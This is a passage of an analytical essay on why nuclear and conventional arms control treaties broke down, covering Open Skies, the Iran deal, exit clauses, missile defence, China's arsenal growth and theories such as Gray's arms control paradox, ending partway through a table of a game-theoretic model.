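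The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty in three main ways. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also kept flights at least ten kilometres from Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty allowed such a gap along the border of a non-member state, and Russia, unlike nearly all other countries, recognises both regions as states. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise. By then the United States had responded to the earlier limits with its own, including a cap on the length of Russian flights over Hawaii.

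Trump's administration also argued that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty by photographing critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. This charge was weaker than the complaints about access, because the treaty was meant to let members photograph the ground, and commercial satellites could by then take pictures about as sharp. Russia's restrictions on flights were breaches, or close to it, but they affected a small part of the country and most flights went ahead. The United States didn't have to show that they were a material breach in order to leave, because the Open Skies Treaty did not even have a supreme interests test. Under the text published by the Government of Canada, the other members only had to hold a conference within 60 days of the notice to consider the effect of the withdrawal.

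Congress had tried to slow the US exit from the Open Skies Treaty. A defence law passed in December 2019 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave formal notice. The administration gave notice on 22 May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. Justice Department lawyers later concluded that the requirement unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to leave treaties. Democratic committee leaders called the exit unlawful, but no court ruled on it.

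Waiting the 120 days required by statute could have changed the outcome. If the Trump administration had notified Congress on 22 May 2020 and then waited, it could have given notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 19 September at the earliest. The six-month notice period would have ended on 19 March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president, and Biden could have revoked the notice. Instead the United States left on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election. Biden had criticized the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russia's violations. We can't know whether he would have withdrawn if the United States had still been a member. But staying in would have required only a letter, whereas rejoining meant defending Russia's compliance record and perhaps winning 67 Senate votes.

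After the United States left, Russia had few allies in the treaty. NATO's remaining members could still fly over Russia and pass the images to Washington, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. It asked those members to promise in writing not to share the images, and did not get the assurances it wanted. On 15 January 2021 its foreign ministry announced that Russia would leave too, and said the Americans had used a "fictitious pretext" and upset the balance of interests among the members. Russia formally withdrew on 18 December. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* still lists 32 other parties, but the treaty no longer includes the two countries whose forces it was mainly meant to open to observation.

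### The Iran deal, where compliance was not enough

Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and he could not have won the vote if he had. When opponents tried to bring a resolution against the deal to a vote that September, 58 senators sided with them and 42 blocked it. Those 42 votes were enough to protect a political commitment, but a treaty would have needed 25 more. Because the deal was only a political commitment, a later president could leave it without giving notice.

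The deal's limits were strict while they lasted. Besides the caps on enrichment and on stored uranium, Iran cut the number of centrifuges it used for enrichment to 5,060, from about 19,000 installed before the deal. It also poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. The Obama administration estimated that, under the deal, Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously, and they could track uranium from the time it was mined and centrifuge parts from the time they were made.

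The inspectors reported every three months, and until the American exit they found Iran keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its cap on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected the excess. The Trump administration told Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying. In October Trump stopped certifying the deal, arguing mainly that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving, and by November it had restored all its sanctions.

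He had two main criticisms of the deal. The first was that key limits were temporary. Those on centrifuges began to loosen after ten years, and those on enrichment and stored uranium ended after fifteen, in January 2031. Iran could comply fully until then and then legally build a large enrichment industry, with sanctions lifted and its economy recovered, which would cut the time it needed to make a bomb to weeks. The second was that the deal put no limits on Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The accompanying UN resolution only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.

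Defenders replied that some obligations lasted much longer. Inspectors would have watched uranium mines and mills for 25 years, and Iran's promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons had no end date. They also argued that missiles were far more dangerous with nuclear warheads, and that adding missiles to the talks would have prevented a deal.

The critics were right that Iran's compliance did not show that the limits were sufficient. But by leaving in 2018, the United States made the expiry problem worse. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, while European governments tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on stored uranium and on enrichment, more than eleven years before they were due to expire. In 2021 it ended the additional inspections and began enriching to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Trump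 promised a better deal, but no administration has obtained one. The complaint about missiles was also fair, because Iran has fired large numbers of conventional missiles at Israel since 2024. But that was a reason to seek a further agreement, and it's hard to see how ending the nuclear limits helped.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June the agency's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. That agreement is separate and permanent, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. UN sanctions returned in September, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began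 a new war on Iran.

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference two months later, many Western delegations wanted to express concern about the board's finding, the Arms Control Association reported, while Iran objected to the attacks on its inspected facilities. Both complaints have merit. Complying with the 2015 limits did not excuse Iran from answering older questions about undeclared material. But the United States left the deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran was keeping to those limits, so a government considering a similar deal has reason to ask what it would gain by complying.

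### Does an easy exit help or harm?

Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance. Governments cannot foresee how a treaty will turn out, so they join more readily and accept deeper limits if they can leave a bad bargain. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that a right to leave protects a member if others leave first. But Helfer also points out, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, that a government with this right may quit, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Its partners know this, so they have less reason to invest in the treaty.

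Clinton's handling of the test ban is good evidence for the insurance argument. When he decided to support a complete ban in 1995, he announced that he would be prepared to withdraw under its supreme interests clause if his advisers could no longer vouch for an important type of warhead without testing. The clause made it safer for him to sign, but it did not persuade the Senate, where opponents doubted that any president would use it.

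*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied how negotiators design exit clauses, using a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60 percent of the treaties had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Notice periods tended to be longer when a treaty faced an enforcement problem, in which each party gains by cheating while the others comply. Some treaties instead faced a commitment problem, in which a government wants to bind itself or its successors against later temptation. These tended to have longer waiting periods, the initial period during which nobody may leave. Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law*, argues that such details keep governments from exploiting exit clauses. The sample covers every subject and consists mostly of bilateral treaties. It shows how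 governments write exit clauses, but not whether the clauses work.

Nuclear treaties fit this pattern badly. They have a serious enforcement problem, since a state gains a great deal by secretly building missiles while its rival disarms, yet their notice periods are short. Finke calculates that four months would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in the Koremenos and Nau study, and New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require only three. None of the five treaties in the table has a waiting period. Governments probably fear discovering a dangerous build-up and then being bound for a year by limits that their rival is ignoring.

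Exits are also rare in general. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, and found that at least one party had left only 191 of them, or 3.5 percent. Parties have given notice of withdrawal from four of the five treaties in the table. That sample is tiny, and people study these treaties partly because they broke down, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an exit clause matters most when the parties are military rivals.

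Easy exit is also supposed to reduce cheating, because a government that finds a treaty too burdensome can leave it openly instead. Russia did not withdraw from the INF Treaty or New START, apparently because leaving would have freed the United States from the limits as well. Easy exit does little to prevent violations by a government that wants the other side to stay in the treaty.

A longer notice period would not stop a government that is determined to leave. The 1922 naval treaty required two years' notice but no reasons. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. The delay at least gave the other navies time to prepare. Article XV of the draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines the supreme interests test with twelve months' notice.

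Delay helps most when one government wants to leave but the country as a whole does not. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no party could give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020. Biden brought it back the following February, less than four months later. When Trump began a second withdrawal in 2025, the three-year waiting period had passed, so only the year's notice was required.

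## Did rivalry and new weapons make the limits obsolete?

Exit clauses allowed governments to leave the treaties, but they don't explain why governments wanted to. When New START expired, American officials argued that it was outdated. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, Rubio (2026) wrote that China's build-up had made agreements between Washington and Moscow alone "obsolete". DiNanno added that Russia was developing weapons the treaty did not cover. Russian officials make a similar complaint about American missile defences, which no treaty has limited since 2002.

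All of them assume that a treaty fails when the forces it was built around change. If they are right, the treaties should have broken down fairly soon after such changes, and the governments should have had no practical way to update the limits.

### Why limits on missiles came with limits on defences

The 1972 agreements rested on a calculation about retaliation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, expects 400 to survive a surprise attack, and thinks that 200 reaching the attacker would be enough to deter an attack. If the attacker's defences can stop 100 warheads, 300 get through, which is more than enough. If they can stop 300, only 100 get through, so the country needs 500 to survive. At the same survival rate, that requires a force of 1,250, and the country can no longer accept a limit of 1,000.

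The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited defences and offensive missiles together. In May 1972, the American delegation formally stated that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. New START limited only offensive weapons, but its preamble still referred to the connection between offensive and defensive weapons.

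### The ABM withdrawal and Russia's response

In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The Clinton administration proposed amending the ABM Treaty to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. Bush then chose to leave the treaty, and its limits on missile defence ended in June 2002.

A new threat partly explains the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1972 no small hostile state was close to having a missile that could reach the United States, and by 2001 North Korea was working on one. But the treaty regulated the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each, and that balance had changed much less. Perkovich attributes the withdrawal partly to a long-standing American hope that defence could become stronger than attack, although physics and economics favour the attacker. The two governments had amended the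 treaty in 1974, so they could have amended it again if both had wanted to.

Russia's first response was mild. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it declared it was no longer bound by START II, and so kept its land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Its deployed strategic force continued to shrink for most of the next decade.

In 2018 Putin announced several new weapons, which he presented as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Their designs fit that explanation. The Avangard glider can manoeuvre on its way to the target, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile could fly around missile defences, and the Poseidon torpedo would travel beneath them. But the announcement came sixteen years after the withdrawal, and Soviet engineers had been working on gliders since the 1980s. The end of the treaty was probably not Russia's only motive for developing these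 weapons.

### The dispute over Golden Dome

For years, the United States answered Russian complaints about its missile defences by pointing out that they could not stop a Russian attack. By the early 2020s it had 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles. If commanders fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage 11, less than one percent of the 1,549 warheads Russia last declared. The Trump administration in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2022 both stated in policy reviews that the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against a large Russian or Chinese attack. Russia had also agreed, in the preamble to New START, that the defences existing in 2010 did not undermine either side's offensive forces.

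This answer is convincing for Russia but less so for China. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China keeps perhaps 34 warheads at most with its operational forces.

In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from missiles fired by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Since the peers are Russia and China, the government could no longer say it was not trying to stop their missiles.

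So far, the plan is more modest than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that a first stage, due by 2028, would defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. The figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and outsiders can't reconcile them because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office.

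Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, so they agree with the older official view that Russian missiles could get through. But they expect Russia and China to respond, because both will plan for what the system might become. This seems right, since a new missile or submarine takes many years to build and then serves for decades. A Russian planner choosing one today has to guess what American defences will look like in the 2040s. The simplest response is to put more warheads on existing missiles.

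When Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year, he warned that American interceptors in space could nullify the effort and that Russia would respond. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks Putin would have used an extension to obstruct Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system (*No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, 2026). He may be right, but a country that expects to face stronger defences will be reluctant to limit its missiles, as President Johnson recognised in 1967.

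### The weapons New START left out

DiNanno complained that New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets deployed American weapons against everything Russia owns, but Russia does have far more non-strategic weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were for strategic forces. That leaves about 2,000 for shorter-range, non-strategic weapons, though Kristensen and Korda think the whole stockpile is closer to 4,400. Schneider notes that the roughly 200 American non-strategic weapons are all bombs for fighter aircraft, which have limited range and might not survive a first strike. He fears that Russia could exploit the imbalance in a European war.

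However, this gap can't explain why limits that were acceptable in 2010 became unacceptable in 2026. It already existed when the Senate approved New START, and senators asked for a later agreement to deal with it. It has not grown much since. The State Department reported in March 2026 that it saw no sign of a large-scale increase in these Russian warheads, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that a significant rise the United States predicted in 2020 has not happened. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its theatre weapons after 1991, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that Moscow withdrew about 13,000 of them.

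Russia's new strategic weapons are a better example of a treaty falling behind technology. New START did not cover Poseidon and Burevestnik because they are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers. Russia says Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, but several earlier tests failed catastrophically, and Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably years from deployment. DiNanno also accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. Deploying such a weapon would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

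New START covered some of the weapons Putin announced in 2018. It counted Avangard, which rides on an intercontinental missile, and would have counted Sarmat, a heavy missile that is more than eight years late. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes a recent Sarmat flight as the first known success since April 2022. The treaty also let either side raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the consultative commission, though the other side did not have to accept a limit. Poseidon and Burevestnik were a good reason to negotiate an addition to the treaty, but a weaker one for giving up the limits on Russia's other strategic weapons, which American defences also could not stop.

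Russia and China worry more about accurate long-range conventional weapons. New START counted conventional warheads on intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, but not cruise missiles on ships. If a country could destroy a rival's silos, radars and command posts without using nuclear weapons, the rival would have to decide whether to respond by starting a nuclear war. Perkovich lists fear of such an attack among China's reasons for building more missiles.

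Ukraine has shown that even cheap conventional weapons can damage a nuclear force. Its drones hit several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60. Negotiators could hardly limit every drone or cruise missile that might reach an airfield. *After the New START treaty*, a fact sheet from the Deep Cuts group of arms control experts, instead recommends transparency about long-range conventional weapons.

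### How fast is China building up?

China's build-up is the largest change in nuclear forces since 2010. Rubio puts its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda estimate about 620 warheads in January 2026. In 2021 independent researchers found three new silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into these silos, but Korda's team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

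The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add between 76 and 95 a year, depending on whether the deadline is the end of 2030 or the beginning. It added roughly that many each year in the early 2020s, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose by only 20 in 2025, and the Pentagon also reported slower production through 2024. Plutonium may be one constraint, because China can't currently make large quantities, although two new reactors could change that. In 2022 the Pentagon projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has not repeated that figure.

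Schneider thinks the official estimates are too low. He cites a 2025 speech in which Trump told American generals and admirals that China would be "equal" in five years, and infers that China is adding about 200 warheads a year. Even at that rate, it would have about 1,620 at the start of 2031, less than half the current American stockpile of about 3,700. If China mounted all 1,620 on missiles, however, it would have slightly more deployed than New START allowed the United States. American concern about the trend is therefore reasonable, but China is not yet the "peer" that Rubio expects it to become.

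### Why China refuses limits and the United States demands them

On 6 February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Liang reports that Shen repeated China's long-standing position that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. Together those two countries own almost 86 percent of the world's warheads.

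A treaty with the United States and Russia would be awkward for China. Unequal ceilings would bind China to an inferior position, as the naval treaties did to Japan, which eventually left them. An equal ceiling near the old New START limit would permit the build-up that the United States wants to stop. Inspections would also be risky, because a small force survives partly by keeping an enemy unsure where its weapons are.

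In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) finds that the American and Chinese governments each consider their own strategy defensive and the other's aggressive. Chinese analysts note that the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and wants to be able to limit the damage from an enemy's retaliation. They conclude that it is preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. American officials deny this and say they would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances. Many American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, and China's unexplained build-up adds to that fear. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement soon.

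China's argument about the size of the arsenals is fair, but it does not justify refusing every smaller step. According to the Pentagon, China has also shown no interest in an agreement to notify the United States of missile launches, even though such an agreement would not limit any weapons. Talks between senior officials in November 2023 had no lasting follow-up. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), an analyst from the International Crisis Group said after the Shenzhen summit that China had avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair.

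American officials want China included in nuclear limits because the United States might have to deter two nuclear powers at once. Schneider worries about simultaneous attacks on Taiwan and a NATO country. Under a treaty with Russia alone, the American arsenal would stay fixed while China's grew, and DiNanno argues that China used this restraint to expand.

The demand may also be a way of avoiding limits. *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026) quotes William Alberque, a former NATO official, as saying there was "no real chance" of China entering arms control. Perkovich argues that recent American administrations have offered China terms they knew it would reject, to help win funding at home for new weapons. Trump has been less rigid than Rubio. He said in January 2026 that he would like China to take part but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

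### The arithmetic of three arsenals

Even with all three governments at the table, some of their goals could not be met together. Let U, R and C be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Suppose the United States wants at least as many as the other two combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States:

U ≥ R + C

R ≥ U

Together, these demands require Russia's arsenal to be at least as large as Russia's and China's combined, which is possible only if China has no warheads. If Russia had 1,550 warheads and China 620, the United States would want 2,170 to match both. Russia would then build up to 2,170 to match it, the United States would want 2,790, and each further round would add 620.

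The problem can be solved if one government asks for less. Suppose the United States accepts 80 percent of the combined Russian and Chinese total, and Russia still insists on equality with the United States. Both demands can then be met, but only if the United States and Russia each have at least four times as many warheads as China. That means at least 2,480 each if China has 620, and 4,000 each if China has 1,000. In practice the United States already accepts a lower proportion, since its stockpile of 3,700 is about 74 percent of the Russian and Chinese total.

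Few American strategists openly demand an arsenal as large as Russia's and China's combined. In a 2025 Heritage Foundation report quoted by Schneider, Robert Peters says that the United States does not need a strategic arsenal larger than those two combined. He still recommends about 4,625 deployed weapons by 2050.

How many warheads the United States needs depends on what it plans to do with them. If it only wants to be able to retaliate, it needs enough warheads left after an attack to inflict unacceptable damage on both Russia and China, and an extra Chinese warhead matters only if it threatens those surviving warheads. If it wants to destroy Chinese missiles before launch, every new silo is another target, and at two warheads per silo, 320 silos would require 640 more warheads. A treaty among the three countries would therefore be much easier if the United States gave up the aim of destroying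 Chinese missiles before launch, which China also regards as the most threatening part of American strategy.

Russia makes a similar demand, that British and French weapons be included. If Russia insisted on matching the three Western arsenals combined while the United States insisted on matching Russia, no agreement would be possible even if China were left out. Soviet negotiators raised the same issue during the Cold War and signed treaties anyway, so such demands can be negotiable.

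### Linkage in two other agreements

Russia suspended New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but it promised to keep to the treaty's limits because they still suited it well enough. Russia's reasons for two earlier suspensions also combined complaints about an agreement with wider disputes.

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty is the clearest case of a treaty whose original basis disappeared. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal ceilings, including 20,000 tanks each, so that neither could launch a surprise invasion. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits on alliances with limits on individual countries.

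The adapted treaty never took effect. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO governments refused to do so until Russia kept its promises to remove its troops from Georgia and Moldova. This was a form of linkage, although the dispute was partly related to the treaty, because the adapted version required a country's consent to foreign forces on its soil. In 2007 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the original treaty, citing NATO's enlargement and its members' failure to ratify the new version. He also objected to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, which the treaty did not cover. Governments had found a way to update the CFE Treaty, but a political dispute stopped them from using it.

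The plutonium agreement had little to do with changes in military forces. The two countries had promised to dispose of enough plutonium for about 17,000 warheads by using it as reactor fuel, which would make it much harder to turn back into weapons. The American fuel factory ran far over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute and bury the American plutonium instead. Russia objected that the United States could later dig it up and purify it. The agreement required both sides to approve a change of method, so Russia had a legitimate complaint.

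But Russia's conditions for resuming the agreement went far beyond plutonium. In October 2016 Putin demanded that the United States lift its sanctions, compensate Russia for the damage they had done, and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO since 2000. On the day he announced the suspension, Washington broke off talks with Moscow about a ceasefire in Syria. The United States could have resolved a technical objection, but no American president was likely to accept Putin's other demands in return for the disposal of surplus plutonium.

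### Did bad relations end the treaties?

The history of arms control since 1963 does not fit the claim critics used to make, that rivals can agree on limits only when relations are so good that they don't need them.

| Date | Relations at the time | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| August 1963 | Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis | Signed the partial test ban |
| May 1972 | The United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally | Signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement |
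| January 1980 | The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan | Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside |
| December 1987 | Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan | Signed the INF Treaty |
| June 2002 | The two countries were cooperating against al-Qaeda | The United States left the ABM Treaty |
| April 2010 | Twenty months after Russia's war with Georgia | Signed New START |
| February 2018 | Four years after Russia annexed Crimea | Both met New START's limits |
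| February 2023 | A year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Russia suspended New START |

The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in 1963, 1972 and 1987 despite their hostility, and the ABM Treaty ended even though relations were fairly good. In 1972 the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against the United States, and in 2023 the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. Only the later war stopped a treaty from working. One difference is that North Vietnam could not attack bomber bases in the United States, while Ukraine was striking Russian bases that American inspectors had the right to visit. Another is that Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted their agreement enough to keep it separate from the war.

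Disputes over treaties have also harmed US-Russian relations. Perkovich thinks restraint in weapons can help create better relations as well as follow from them. Putin has complained about the end of the ABM Treaty for more than twenty years, and the 9M729 dispute convinced many in Washington that Russia could not be trusted. But no treaty dispute comes close to explaining Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which damaged relations more than all of those disputes combined. The war affected New START more than the reverse.

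Poor relations did the most harm by preventing governments from adapting the limits to new weapons. Between 1972 and 1991, both superpowers put multiple warheads on their missiles and developed new cruise missiles, and their negotiators responded with SALT II, the INF Treaty and START I. Washington and Moscow have agreed on no new limits since New START in 2010, though both say the old ones are outdated.

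## Is arms control bound to fail?

Some strategists think the treaties were bound to collapse, because states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to achieve it. If they are right, better drafting or stricter inspections could not have saved the treaties. Others think enemies often have good reasons to limit their weapons, and look for the particular obstacles that stop them from doing so.

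### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray set out the pessimistic argument in *House of Cards* (1992), whose subtitle is *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He called it the Arms Control Paradox. It has four premises:

1. States arm because they have political conflicts. Their weapons are a symptom of the conflict and not its cause.
2. The worse the conflict, the more useful limits would be, because war is more likely.
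3. The worse the conflict, the more each state values its weapons, and the less willing it is to give up any that matter.
4. States on good terms can easily agree on limits but gain little from them, because they were unlikely to fight anyway.

If all four are true, arms control is either impossible or unimportant. Gray used to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" He thought the joke applied to the 1990s as well as the 1920s.

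The fourth premise is convincing. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, and neither wants a treaty to protect it from the other. The third premise is weaker, because governments do not value all their weapons equally. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s but kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles, which could reach both the same European targets and the United States.

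Gray's supporters can point out that some Cold War treaties restrained very little. The 1972 Interim Agreement, for example, let both sides add warheads to their missiles. Other treaties came when relations were already improving, a point Jervis partly concedes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Writing as the Cold War was ending, he credited the recent success of arms control mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, and less to new technology or clever ideas.

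But no treaty could count against the paradox if every weak one is taken as proof that arms control is impossible between enemies, and every strong one as proof that the parties were no longer enemies. A fair test needs a measure of hostility that does not depend on whether the two sides signed a treaty. By most such measures, the superpowers were still enemies when they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

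### The argument in 2026

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) updates Gray's argument. Dodge wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group in Virginia. She lists five beliefs that she thinks have misled American governments for a century: that trade makes rivals peaceful, that negotiating improves relations, that other countries will show restraint if the United States does, that rivals think as Americans do, and that rivals will keep their promises or the United States can make them.

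Trachtenberg (2025) applies Gray's first and third premises to Russia and China in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. American officials want treaties to preserve stability, but Russia and China want to overturn the international order that those officials consider stable. Their new weapons serve that aim, so he thinks neither country will bargain them away.

Dodge also argues that democracies usually obey treaties while authoritarian states break them when convenient, so a treaty can leave the United States worse off than having none. She cites German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and German and Japanese warships that exceeded the naval limits between the world wars. Russia's 9M729 missile fits this pattern too. But the United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it, and it left the Iran deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran was keeping to the main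 limits.

Dodge's claim that no adversary reciprocated American unilateral reductions is too strong. Moscow answered Bush's 1991 pledge on non-strategic weapons with larger withdrawals. But one such exchange doesn't show that restraint usually works, and China has expanded its arsenal while the American one stayed roughly constant. The end of the ABM Treaty is also a good example for Dodge's side. Russia and the United States signed a treaty reducing their deployed warheads that same year, though many people had expected an arms race.

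Trachtenberg has trouble explaining why Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Dodge's answer is that hostile governments use arms control to hold back American programmes. This is plausible, but it means hostile governments want limits, at least on each other, which gives them something to trade. Dodge does not go as far as Gray. She recommends that a "red team" of sceptics advise every American negotiation, and that each administration tell Congress in advance how it would punish violations, the problem Iklé raised in 1961. These recommendations make sense only if some agreements could be worth having.

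### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had answered Gray's third premise three decades earlier in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which gave the classic definition of arms control. They argued that enemies can share interests, even in their military plans. Jervis explains that this claim was surprising in the 1950s, when many Americans thought whatever helped the Soviet Union must hurt the United States.

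If a nuclear war would destroy them both, two governments may disagree about almost everything and still prefer peace. Fear of a surprise attack could start such a war even if neither wants it, so both are safer if their weapons can survive an attack. Hostility makes this kind of war more likely, so it can make an agreement more valuable to both sides.

Jervis also criticizes the theory for treating the two sides as interchangeable and frightened. That fits the usual account of 1914, but in the 1930s the danger came from an aggressive state that others failed to deter. A government facing such a state might want its enemy's missiles to be vulnerable.

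Gray took this view of American strategy. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and he argued that this promise would not be believable if neither side could gain by striking first. Jervis replied that any fighting between nuclear powers could get out of control, so even a limited response would frighten an attacker. In the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer ordered an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. The dispute is partly about what deters an attack, so evidence about treaties alone cannot settle it.

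### Three purposes in one treaty

Enemies can also sign a treaty because each expects to gain an advantage over the other. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims, each based on a different view of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and military culture want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them.

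Two rivals can both gain an advantage from an arms control treaty. The 1922 naval treaty held Japan to a smaller battle fleet than the United States, but the United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger in its own region.

Maurer's main example is the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted to build Safeguard, a system with twelve sites. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency thought all such defences were dangerous and wanted to ban them. In August 1969 the first phase of Safeguard survived a tied Senate vote only because the vice president supported it. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to favour strict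 limits that would at least hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

In the final treaty, supporters of stability got tight limits without an end date, while supporters of advantage got permission for research and some testing. Supporters of advantage also got a withdrawal clause, which they had insisted on over the objections of Soviet negotiators and some of their own colleagues. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty, because they thought limits on defences would allow deep cuts in missiles. By the late 1990s many supporters of advantage believed that missile defence technology was ready and that North Korea and similar states made it necessary. They stopped supporting the treaty, and the United States withdrew.

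This account explains both why enemies made an agreement and why one of them later left. But it draws mainly on American records, since evidence of Soviet motives is scarce. It also doesn't specify how much support a treaty can lose before it collapses, so it explains past collapses more easily than it predicts future ones.

### When can a state do without inspections?

Enemies rarely agree to limit their weapons, which is puzzling if both can gain from limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that buying weapons to get one's way is wasteful, because the two sides could negotiate the same outcome and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in, and they try to explain why states so often refuse.

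In their model, state A wants to stop state B from acquiring a new weapon. In each round, the two divide something of value, such as influence over a disputed region. A can offer B a larger share in return for a promise not to arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends, and A may attack B or build weapons of its own.

Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal without inspections, in which A relies on satellites, spies and other means of its own. With simplified letters, it is:

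δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The table defines each symbol and gives values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: how much each state values the next round compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of arming produces the new weapon | 0.2 |
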